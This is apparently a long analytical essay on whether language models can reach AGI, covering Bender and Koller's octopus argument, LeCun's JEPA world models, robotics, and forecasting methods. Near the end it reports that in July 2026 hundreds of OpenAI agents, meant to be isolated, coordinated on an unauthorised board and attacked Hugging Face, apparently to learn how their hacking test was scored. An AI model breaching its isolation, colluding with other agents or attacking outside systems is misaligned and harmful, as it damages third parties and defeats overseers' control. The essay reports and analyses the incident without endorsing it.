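Whether learning after deployment counts as a new paradigm should depend on the design. Nightly fine-tuning on the day's work uses the same network and often the same loss as before, so it would be odd to call it a new paradigm just because it happens after release. If a general-purpose loop of this kind reached AGI, it would refute the whole-system claim and, on most readings, the scaffold claim. At the other extreme, if someone invented a learning rule that worked just as well from random weights, pretraining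 on text would be an optional head start. That would vindicate Byrnes, who expects AGI to need a more brain-like algorithm, and Sutton, who wants systems that learn from experience from the beginning.

Many designs will probably fall between these. Patel expected companies to release early, limited versions of continual learning and improve them over several years, so there may be no single point at which the systems stop being language models. Roitblat's objection would also apply to designs in which engineers have to choose the data and repair the damage after each update, because the engineers would be doing part of the learning.

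Byrnes predicts that a closed group of language models, whatever people call such a system, can't invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights. When a reader pointed to a new system whose progress resembled that of human mathematicians, Byrnes replied that it relied on Lean to check its proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without a proof assistant. His prediction would be wrong if a group of models developed a new field without an outside checker and used it to train later versions that could extend the field further.

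## Text, perception and the physical world

A language model that kept learning after deployment might still learn mostly from text. Computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that text alone can't teach a model what words mean. Yann LeCun argues that text contains too little information about how the physical world behaves, and that predicting text token by token is the wrong way to learn.

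### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define *form* as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a file, and *meaning* as the relation between those forms and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the *communicative intent* behind it, or what the speaker uses it to convey. Someone who hears "Open the window!" and works out what the speaker wants has gone from e to i. They use "language model" to mean any system trained only to predict strings. Because its training data contains expressions but no intents, they conclude that it can't learn the relation between the two.

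In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics, and it gradually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" It doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B used to say that in similar conversations. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear chases A, and she grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it can't connect her words to sticks and bears. When Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, it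 produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

Today's chatbots give much better advice about bears than the octopus did, though this doesn't cleanly test the argument because their training includes more than text prediction. They have also read far more than the octopus, which knew only two people's messages. A web corpus includes survival manuals and physics textbooks. Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people constantly have new things to say and the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that a system without access to the world can only memorise. A model might instead learn from text that sharp sticks pierce things and that bears are stronger than people, and combine those facts in a situation nobody has described.

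The argument is also hard to refute by pointing to a system's performance. Bender and Koller consider a translation system trained on separate bodies of text in two languages, with no paired sentences. They suggest that if it became as accurate as a system trained on human translations, accurate translation might turn out not to require understanding. This position is consistent, but if any success can count as success without understanding, the claim is little help in predicting whether systems will reach AGI defined by performance.

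### Code that comes with its tests

Bender and Koller make the argument more precise using Java, a programming language. They define a program's meaning as the function that takes its inputs to its outputs. They imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, and then asking it to run a program. They agree that this test is unfair, and their point is that it is unfair because the training data don't include what the programs do.

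Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub contains unit tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests. But they say a developer would have to give it the ability to identify and interpret them, and it would then have "partial grounding in addition to the form".

That condition seems too strict. Suppose that a file defines a function `twice` that doubles its input, and a later line reads `assert twice(7) == 14`. A network that predicts text can lower its loss on the 14 by inferring what the function does, even though the line isn't labeled as a test. Ordinary web text contains many such pairs, including sums with answers and commands followed by their output. A real corpus is therefore less purely formal than the one in the thought experiment, at least where one piece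 of text determines another, though it still doesn't contain physical objects such as coconuts.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards goes further, because developers run the programs a model writes and reward it for the ones that work. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only on string prediction, and they say their arguments don't apply when the training data carry information beyond form. Their argument therefore doesn't cover a model trained with feedback from running code. They also write that large language models may end up as important components of a full solution.

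They also allow communicative intents to be about abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and computer file systems. A coding agent that deletes a file and then lists the folder interacts with what the word "file" refers to. For physical objects, they accept that photographs can help if something connects them to the text. Photos with captions might be enough, but unlabelled photos alongside unrelated text would not be.

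Their evidence about children suggests that even captions lack something learners need. Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it, and toddlers pick up the name of an object when an adult is paying attention to it with them. This is good evidence about children but weaker evidence about machines, which can read more text than a person could in thousands of lifetimes.

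### How much a four-year-old has seen

LeCun focuses more on prediction than on meaning. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports a talk LeCun gave in Seoul on 12 October. He said that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in hours. In his view, language turned out to be easy, unlike the real world. He thinks that predicting the next word works for coding and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, but that most information in the world is much less predictable.

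He often compares a model's training text with what a child perceives. According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, he says a typical model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person 400,000 years to read at 12 hours a day. Yet he says a four-year-old has taken in more raw data through sight and touch than the largest model ever trained.

Whether that is true depends on how much data the eyes deliver. A four-year-old has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, so if each fibre carries one byte a second, the two eyes deliver about 2 megabytes a second.

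| Source | Assumptions | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Model's training text | 30 trillion tokens, 3 bytes each | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Child's vision, low estimate | 16,000 hours at 2 megabytes a second | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Child's vision, high estimate | 16,000 hours at 20 megabytes a second | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| All good public text | 300 trillion tokens, an Epoch AI estimate that Xataka cites | 9 × 10¹⁴ |

On the low estimate, the child has received only slightly more data than the model. On the high estimate, the child has received more data than all the good public text contains, so developers couldn't close the gap by collecting more of that text.

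But bytes are a poor measure of what someone can learn. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes on the low estimate, about as much data as 200 novels. LeCun could reply that repetition is useful, since a system can only learn to predict things that have some regularity. People blind from birth are a harder case for him, because they receive none of this visual data and still develop general intelligence. They can touch and move things, which suggests that acting on the world matters more than the quantity of data received.

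The comparison also changes the meaning of LeCun's driving example, since a teenager brings those years of data to her first lesson. A model that had watched enough video might learn to drive quickly too. His complaint would then be more about what developers train models on than about how models learn.

### Predicting what matters

LeCun also objects to making models predict every pixel. Suppose a video shows a coin about to land. A network that must output a single picture of the result, and is penalized for every wrong pixel, does best by averaging heads and tails into a blur that matches neither. It also has to predict details such as the grain of the table and the flicker of the light.

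His alternative is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which he set out in a 2022 position paper. A published summary, *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), explains that JEPA captures how two things depend on each other without generating one from the other. For a video, training works roughly like this:

1. An encoder turns the first part of the video, x, into a list of numbers, s_x, called its representation.
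2. An encoder turns the next part, y, into another representation, s_y.
3. A predictor estimates s_y from s_x, without drawing a picture.
4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the distance between the estimate and s_y.

The encoders can leave out unpredictable details, such as the flicker. But if both encoders left out everything and always returned a row of zeros, every prediction would be perfect and the system would have learned nothing. Designers therefore have to add something that keeps the representations of different scenes distinct.

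To act, the system needs a predictor that also takes an action, a, as an input:

s₍ₜ₊₁₎ = P(sₜ, aₜ)

The system can then predict where a sequence of actions leads and measure how far that is from the goal. It searches for the sequence predicted to end closest to the goal and carries it out. In a set of slides, LeCun (2023) calls this planning by "energy minimization", where a low energy means a good fit with the objective. If a robot has ten possible movements, looking five movements ahead means choosing among 100,000 sequences, and looking 20 ahead means choosing among 10²⁰. LeCun therefore wants several levels of prediction. A top level might plan to get a cup to the sink, and lower levels would work out how to move the arm.

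A language model could still be part of such a system, turning a spoken request into a goal, supplying facts and putting the finished plan into words. At the same event, LeCun granted that language models capture a lot of the knowledge in text, images and video (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). But the world model would do the planning, so the language model would not be central. This puts LeCun close to the whole-system claim.

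LeCun's argument about prediction is strongest for networks that must output a single image. A language model can assign 50% probability to "heads" and 50% to "tails" without averaging the two. Modern video generators also sample one outcome instead of averaging them all. And a model that writes out several plans before choosing one is searching over predicted outcomes, though it does so in words. LeCun still has a point about wasted effort, because the next-token loss penalises a model for failing to guess which of two synonyms an author chose, but nobody has shown how much that waste matters.

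### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build these systems. His company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), and Transformer notes that it did so without plans to generate revenue. LeCun is chairman and Alexandre LeBrun is chief executive. De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, quotes LeCun as saying that the company works on AI for the physical world, so its work isn't about language.

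At the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, an AMI Labs researcher claimed that JEPA has a structural advantage over world models that generate images (Leiphone, *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, 2026). According to Tech Times, preprints from LeCun's circle published that May give a proof about JEPA's training target but also show that current models remain brittle. A proof that the target is sound would be useful, but it wouldn't establish whether a company can train a capable robot with it.

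LeCun hasn't changed his view of language models, though they improved a great deal over the past year. In Paris on 16 September 2026, he called them very limited and said they weren't a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He expects AI to surpass people eventually, but not within three years.

One of his descriptions of language models now looks wrong. In the podcast interview that Xataka reports, he called a language model a system with a gigantic memory and the ability to retrieve from it, not one that invents new solutions. But in Seoul he acknowledged that AI can prove mathematical theorems. A new proof takes more than retrieval, and so do the discoveries of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve.

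### Looking for a world inside the network

LeCun's case would be weaker if text predictors had already learned world models. Researchers look for world models with *probes*, small programs trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. If a simple probe can identify which squares of a game board hold a piece, the network probably represents the board internally.

Transformer describes a positive result from 2022, in which researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Its internal activity came to represent the board, and it used this representation to choose moves. This is awkward for Bender and Koller's argument, because the network used only the notation to learn something about the board it describes. They could answer that the network learned the structure of a board without learning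 that boards or games exist.

A later study, described in Transformer, had the opposite result. Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn driving directions in New York until their predictions were almost flawless. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the networks' behaviour, it was full of nonsensical routes and physically impossible streets.

The difference in results may come from the tasks. In Othello, the legal moves depend on the whole board, so a network that loses track of it will soon make illegal moves. A driver can complete most ordinary journeys using local habits, and a bad map causes trouble mainly when a road is closed. So predicting text can produce a world model, but good predictions don't guarantee one. Both studies used networks trained on a single kind of sequence, and neither tested the effect of adding reinforcement learning. Rewarding a network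 for reaching its destination despite closed roads would favor an accurate map more strongly than rewarding it only for predicting typical directions.

### From watching to acting

Developers already train many language models on images and video as well as text. That answers part of the objection about text, but watching isn't the same as acting. A video of someone turning a key shows the engine starting afterwards, but not what would have happened if they had left the key alone.

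Games can help fill this gap, because a recording can include the player's key presses as well as the picture. General Intuition, an AI company, helped train a world model called MIRA on 10,000 hours of the car-football game Rocket League. According to ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille*, a Finnish trade report, MIRA simulates a match for four players at 20 frames a second and responds to their key presses.

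But simulations that look right can still be wrong. Google's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a world that an agent can move around in for only a few minutes, with few actions beyond walking and jumping. World Labs, a competitor, says such systems show "what a viewer would see, not what is", and includes its own model in that criticism. The head of Odyssey, another world-model company, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2. They need far more data, and companies now pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry.

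Robots provide the most direct test. Google DeepMind built RT-2, from 2023, by taking a model trained on text and images from the web, training it further on robot recordings, and having it write movements as tokens. In situations missing from the robot recordings, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, though it didn't always succeed. Its model, π0.5, also started from a model trained on images and text. These results suggest that knowledge from the web carries over to physical tasks, which LeCun's account gives less reason to expect.

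His own approach has some support too. Transformer reports that a robot running V-JEPA 2, Meta's version of JEPA, moved objects it hadn't seen before on command. Meta's researchers had trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video, and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. That is impressively little robot data, but the video is more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, so V-JEPA 2 doesn't yet learn about the world from as little experience as a child does.

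In 2026 the video company Runway began to combine these ideas. Germanidis, in *Runway*, an essay that his company sponsored, says that its robotics model Praxis-1 reuses what a network has learned from video, because video is plentiful and robot data are scarce. Developers then train it for their particular robot. Vincent Mitchell of General Intuition told ETN that AI already surpasses people at many digital tasks but has barely begun on physical ones. In the near future, he expects thousands of kinds of robot that each do a narrow, well-defined job. (He has an interest in the matter, since his company sells an alternative to language models.)

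All of this is compatible with LeCun's remark about the 10-year-old, but it doesn't show that he is right about the reason. Robots built on language models and those built on JEPA both lack data about physical actions, and neither has come close to a child's range of skills.

### What a scaffold could supply

A scaffold can connect a model to a camera or a robot arm, but the model must already be able to use what it receives. Catching a ball or folding a shirt almost certainly requires training on movement, because a robot has to correct its grip many times a second and a language model that reasons at length before each correction would be too slow. Such training can modify an existing language model instead of replacing it. RT-2's developers changed the weights of an existing model, so a success of this kind would count against the post-training claim if the model performed the task without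 a scaffold.

For slower decisions, a scaffold could supply the world model as a tool. A language model might propose a bracket for a shelf, send the design to an engineering simulator, and revise it if the simulator predicts that the bracket will bend. This is the loop Kambhampati recommends for planning, with a simulator as the checker. Its reliability depends on the simulator's accuracy, and simulators can predict how a bracket will behave much better than what will happen in a crowded kitchen.

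LeCun told the Seoul audience that a system acting in "the real world or the digital world" must be able to predict the consequences of its actions. In the digital world, a system can often try an action and check the result instead. A coding agent, for example, can change a copy of the program, run the tests and undo the change if they fail. This doesn't help with actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or deleting a company's only copy of its records.

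Language-model agents can also carry out long plans on computers, sometimes with results their developers regret. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). If so, they pursued a goal through a complicated digital environment without the kind of world model he wants to build. They may have succeeded largely through trial and error, but much of the work in an office could be done that way too.

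Whether AGI needs the physical world depends on its definition. OpenAI's definition covers most paid work, which includes much building, cooking and nursing, so a system confined to a computer might not qualify, however good it was. A definition limited to computer work requires some physical knowledge but no robots. An architect has to know that water runs downhill, for example, but models can get much of that knowledge from text, images and simulators.

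LeCun's objection could still apply to office work that nobody can rehearse. Transformer gives the examples of "boost engagement" and "launch in a new market", which workers break down into smaller and smaller steps. An agent can't test a product launch on a copy of the market, so it has to predict how customers and competitors will react. Supporters of world models suspect that language models need a better grasp of cause and effect to do this. They may be right, but so far their systems plan only short, specific tasks, and it isn't obvious that training on videos of kitchens would help a model predict customers' behavior more than training on what customers write.

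## What the distinction changes in forecasts

LeCun thinks AGI needs a different kind of model. Many other researchers think that today's models need only more training and better software around them. If they are right, trends in current systems, such as METR's time horizons, are a guide to when AGI will arrive. If AGI depends on a discovery that nobody has made, those trends could continue for years without leading to it. Byrnes compares language models to the chess program Stockfish. Each new version easily beats the one before, but none is going to take over the world. JWS wrote in 2024 that breakthroughs are by definition impossible to predict, and that extending lines on graphs is unreliable for anyone who thinks AGI needs a breakthrough.

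### When the question is a crux

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability p that additions to current systems are enough for AGI. Let A be the chance of AGI by some date if they are enough, and B the chance of AGI by the same date if it needs a discovery. The overall chance is

P = pA + (1 − p)B

The numbers below are purely illustrative, and A is 60% throughout.

| B | Overall chance if p = 0.8 | Overall chance if p = 0.2 | Difference |
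|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 56% | 44% | 12 points |
| 5% | 49% | 16% | 33 points |

If an enthusiast with p = 0.8 and a skeptic with p = 0.2 both think a discovery would probably come soon, their forecasts of AGI are only 12 percentage points apart. If both think it would take decades, the forecasts are 33 points apart. The difference equals the gap in p multiplied by A − B, so the dispute over language models affects a forecast only to the extent that needing a discovery would delay AGI.

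B can also depend on how good language models become. *beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), a forum post, still doesn't expect transformers to become transformative AI, but now considers it more likely that they will speed up the search for new architectures. On this view, better models raise B even though p stays low. Byrnes disagrees, because he expects language models to help with that search in about the way Google and the software library PyTorch already do.

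### Forecasts that set p to one

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* projected AI progress by adding up growth in computing power, improvements in algorithms and "unhobbling". By this he meant removing limitations that stop a model from using abilities it already has, for example with RLHF, chain of thought, tools or a scaffold. He concluded that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

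The word "unhobbling" implies that language models already have the abilities general intelligence requires, which skeptics dispute. A hobbled horse can run once its legs are untied, but if a language model lacks a required ability, removing limitations won't supply it. The progress of reasoning models since 2024 supports Aschenbrenner's view that additions can produce very large gains. It doesn't show that the remaining gap between these models and AGI comes from limits on abilities they already have.

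Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model estimates how fast AI would advance as developers use more computing power and improve their algorithms. Davidson states on the opening page that AGI comes from improving and scaling existing approaches, without a new paradigm. In *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, JWS complains that this turns the biggest point of disagreement into an assumption. The complaint is a little harsh, since Davidson stated the assumption openly, but it is a fair warning to anyone who quotes the model's results without it. The model estimates A in the formula above, so a reader who wants an overall forecast still has to choose p and B.

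### How long a discovery might take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that even skeptics should give B a fairly high value. He granted, for the sake of argument, that language models can't become AGI, and asked how long the missing discovery would take.

He answers with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last for about as long again as it already has. The transformer appeared nine years ago, in 2017, so by this rule the next discovery of that size is probably about nine years away.

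One way to derive his figures is to suppose that the whole gap between the two discoveries is L years, that a years of it have passed, and that we have no idea how far through it we are. The fraction a/L is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The remaining wait is longer than t years if L is greater than a + t, or in other words if a/L is less than a/(a + t). The chance of that is

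P(wait > t) = a / (a + t)

With a = 9, the chance of waiting more than nine years is 9/18, or 50%. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, so the chance of a discovery within three years is 25%. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so a = 16 for a discovery of that size, and the chance of one within a little over five years is 25%.

Alexander concludes that someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should still see a 25% chance of that paradigm arriving in the next three to five years. He notes that people who expect language models to reach AGI think it will take about that long.

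This is a good reply to anyone who treats the need for a new paradigm as a reason to ignore AGI. It is a much weaker argument that needing one would cause little delay, because the comparison is between the skeptic's early scenario and the enthusiast's typical one. By the same formula, the skeptic's typical wait is nine years for a discovery like the transformer, with a 25% chance of more than 27, and 16 years for one like deep learning, with a 25% chance of more than 48.

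The result also depends on which past discovery the missing one resembles. Alexander lists several landmarks on the way to current language models, and the formula gives very different answers for them:

| Last discovery of similar size | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| RLHF and chatbots (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
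| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander uses the transformer and deep learning because skeptics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong with transformers. This seems reasonable for LeCun, who still wants deep neural networks but would train them differently. Byrnes is harder to place because he thinks the human cortex runs a learning algorithm that nobody has worked out.

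The release of o1-preview is a recent case near the top of the table. OpenAI released it three months after eggsyntax wrote that AGI might be at least one significant breakthrough away. If its reinforcement learning on long chains of thought counts as a new paradigm, that paradigm arrived almost at once. Forecasters who don't count it should say how large a change would qualify.

The formula does passably on an older case. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given a 50% chance of the next landmark by 1985. The landmark didn't come until 2010, which was somewhat unlikely under the formula, since it gave a 21% chance of a wait at least that long.

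Alexander thinks the wait will probably be shorter than the formula gives, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and AI will increasingly help them. But he also says the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving. If so, much of the added research isn't aimed at the discovery that skeptics think is missing.

He expects that if progress stalled, companies would spend a few months trying proposals they already had, and one would work. That could happen only if somebody had already proposed the right idea. This is possible (LeCun would nominate JEPA), but it is a separate assumption that Lindy's Law does not support.

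AGI might also need more than one discovery. Suppose it needs both a new way to learn on the job and a new kind of world model, and each has an independent 25% chance of arriving within three years. The chance that both arrive in that time is then about 6%.

### From the discovery to AGI

Alexander's formula gives a date for the discovery, which someone then has to turn into AGI. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he argues that developers spent most of that time scaling up and could now give a promising new method enough computing power very quickly.

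The time between a discovery and AGI makes a considerable difference. For a forecast of AGI by 2035, nine years after Alexander wrote, his formula for the transformer would make B 50% if the discovery led to AGI immediately. If AGI took another five years, the discovery would have to come by 2030, and B would be 31%. For the illustrative skeptic with p = 0.2 and A = 60%, that delay lowers the overall chance from 52% to 37%.

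Five years may even be too short, since ChatGPT wasn't AGI. Nine years after the transformer, researchers are still arguing about whether its descendants will ever reach AGI. A better paradigm might take less time, but it would need more than computing power. A system that learns from video and physical movement needs a great deal of data that companies have only begun to collect.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, shows how long one existing proposal might take. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies, expects AMI Labs' first public release in about May 2028. It gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a real benchmark by 2028, which would still be far short of AGI. LeCun has indicated that the company may not have a product for about five years.

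Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects this step to be much faster. He thinks the right paradigm will take zero to two years to go from looking irrelevant to AGI to producing *superintelligence*, a system that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He estimates that this will take researchers at most about 30 person-years of work. In the *AI 2027* scenario, which extends progress in language models, it takes millions of person-years.

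His reason is that language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early. A brain-like system would have to learn almost everything for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Getting such a system to a skilled person's level would be very hard, but most of what got it there would also take it further.

A reader replied that developers will have weak versions of a new paradigm before they have a good one, and can combine the weak versions with language models, which would make progress more gradual. The reader also pointed out that computers took many years to pass through the range of human skill in chess and Go. The basic design of a language model would fit in a 30-page guide, but reaching today's models took years of research.

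This objection seems strong, because companies will want to use anything that improves their products, even if it works badly on its own. With a gradual transition, the last step would take longer, but people would see it coming, because the new methods would start to appear in existing products and benchmarks.

If Byrnes is right, by contrast, progress in language models gives almost no warning. He guesses that training a human-level system will take about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card can supply. The size of data centres would then be the wrong basis for a forecast.

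### Skeptics' own dates

People often assume that someone who doubts language models must think AGI is far away. The skeptics' own forecasts show otherwise. Byrnes doesn't believe that language models will ever become superintelligent, with any amount of reinforcement learning or scaffolding, but he expects superintelligence in "probably 5 to 25 years". (He adds "But who knows!", and in 2026 he said it might take more than 25 years or less than five.)

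Byrnes gives reasons for both ends of this range. Only five years separated the first large language models in 2018 from GPT-4, and deep learning was a minor research area as recently as 2012. But some problems stay unsolved for a very long time despite large rewards. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, would earn a million-dollar prize and lasting fame, and he sees no guarantee that billions of dollars would have produced one.

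In a 2024 comment on JWS's essay, Byrnes gave Chollet's forecast as 2038 to 2048. The comment predates o3, which Chollet called a breakthrough, so his forecast may have changed. Byrnes also wrote that LeCun's expectations seemed at least vaguely similar to those of the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whose median he gave as 2050.

LeCun has been clearer in rejecting language models as a route to human-level AI than in predicting when another approach will get there. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he said that an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars invested was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence, an idea he called "complete BS". The report gives no date for the alternative. In September 2026 he said only that AI would not surpass people within three years.

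These skeptics mostly reject forecasts of AGI in the next few years, but not forecasts of AGI within the lifetime of most people now alive. Byrnes calls it "insane" to think that AGI must be either a couple of years away or nothing but hype. He says that even AGI 25 years away would call for planning now, since people routinely plan that far ahead for retirement and climate change.

Conversely, a forecaster could be confident that additions to language models will eventually be enough for AGI, but still expect it to take decades because computing power or training data runs short. In the formula, p would be high but A would be low.

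### Whether safety work can wait

In the same essay, JWS argued that if Chollet is right, that is strong evidence that AI safety work isn't overwhelmingly valuable. Researchers would have very little idea what AGI will look like, so they would find it hard to do anything useful about its dangers. JWS thought that only people who believe scale is enough can be definite enough about AGI to calculate the value of working on it.

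Byrnes agrees with Chollet about language models but rejects this conclusion. He replied with an allegory in which extraordinarily capable aliens are almost certainly coming to Earth at some unknown time, and hardly anyone is preparing. A scientist, Dr. S, then announces that some dots in the sky may be the aliens, only five to ten years away, and people suddenly take an interest. The dots turn out to be small meteors. The aliens are still almost certainly coming at some unknown time, just as they were before the announcement, so Dr. S's mistake isn't evidence that preparation is pointless.

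The aliens stand for AGI and the dots for language models. Dr. S represents anyone who says language models will become AGI without further insights into algorithms.

JWS objected to the start of the story, writing that we don't know that any aliens are coming and see no sign of them, while there are people we could help today. JWS would be upset if donors kept paying for a giant anti-alien laser instead of bednets after the dots had turned out to be meteors.

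Another participant asked whether JWS gave AGI less than a 10% chance within 50 years. JWS was deeply uncertain and doubted that such probabilities made much sense. The disagreement is therefore more about whether AGI in any form is likely enough to plan for than about language models. Byrnes has the stronger case. Human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible, as JWS accepts, and Chollet's own dates for AGI were only 14 to 24 years away when JWS wrote. Those dates are hard to ignore in an argument that starts from "if Chollet is right".

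JWS's point about usefulness is stronger, because some safety research depends on how AGI will work. Methods for monitoring a chain of thought may be useless for a system that doesn't write one. Byrnes thinks most research on making language models safe is irrelevant to the systems he expects. He also complains that many people in AI safety extrapolate from language models to guess how much computing power AGI will need, which companies will build it and which tasks it will do badly.

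But he lists work that doesn't depend on language models. Researchers can study how the brain produces social motives, since AGI may use similar algorithms. Governments and companies can build institutions for cooperating on safety. People can also try to establish basic points that many prominent experts still reject, such as that human extinction is possible. Skepticism about language models is therefore a good reason to switch to other safety work, but a much weaker reason to do none.

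### JWS's predictions, two years later

At the end of the 2024 exchange about Greenblatt's ARC scaffold, JWS listed things that systems built mainly on language models wouldn't do in the "near-ish future". JWS set no dates, apart from one remark about the next 15 years. JWS thought success even less likely with a minimal scaffold. A scaffold that recognised a particular test and switched to code written for it wouldn't have counted.

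JWS predicted that such systems wouldn't consistently win an **adversarial imitation game**, in which a judge who knows how language models fail tries to tell the system from a person. Winning this game is much harder than fooling someone in a casual conversation. JWS had several strategies in mind for the judge but kept them private so that they wouldn't end up in the training data of GPT-5 or GPT-6.

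The prediction probably still holds, because a well-informed judge can find suitable questions. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 82% on *MindTopo*'s easy planning tasks. If a person solves 99% of such puzzles and the results are independent, the person has a 90% chance of getting ten right in a row and the model has a 14% chance. The judge would need puzzles that work in a chat and would have to keep finding new ones as models improved.

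JWS also thought these systems were very unlikely to show **self-directed agency**, such as developing their own agents without human direction. The strongest evidence against this is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

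People had given the agents a test of their hacking skills, and METR thought the main motive for the attack was to understand how the test was scored. So the agents didn't invent a purpose from nothing. But nobody told them to organise themselves or to attack another company, and nothing in JWS's prediction suggests that anything like this would happen within two years. JWS also mentioned *autopoiesis*, the way a living thing keeps producing and maintaining itself, but the attack isn't evidence of that.

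The prediction about faster research matters most for forecasts, because automated research could improve language models or help find their replacement. JWS expected researchers to use language models as tools, but didn't expect the models to speed up science or AI development exponentially.

The companies' figures suggest that models have become more than tools for some of this work. In its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic made these ratings with its own models. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities, and they had to intervene in over half of the intern's successful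 tasks lasting four to eight hours.

An outside test was less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

There is also no sign yet of a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose by about 16 points a year. (The pace did nearly double around April 2024, long before models led much research.)

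Claude's share of the work could rise this much without doubling the speed of research. Suppose Claude does 26% of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 74% as long, so it goes about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to do half of the work. Faster research may also take time to improve released models, so the index can't rule out an acceleration that began in the summer of 2026. JWS's prediction has held so far, but it looks less likely to keep holding than it did a year ago.

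JWS's doubts about robot control have held up better. Robots built on language models can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, but not reliably. JWS wanted a physical equivalent of ARC-AGI, with movements the robot had never practised. That would be a stricter test than tidying another kitchen.

JWS found it "particularly far-fetched" that language models would help to design and build a Dyson sphere, a structure that collects most of a star's energy, within 15 years. This is JWS's most distant prediction, and it can't be confirmed until 2039. Greenblatt thought the ability to build something on that scale would probably come only three to 20 years after AGI. They could therefore agree about what language models can do today and still expect very different things by the 2040s.
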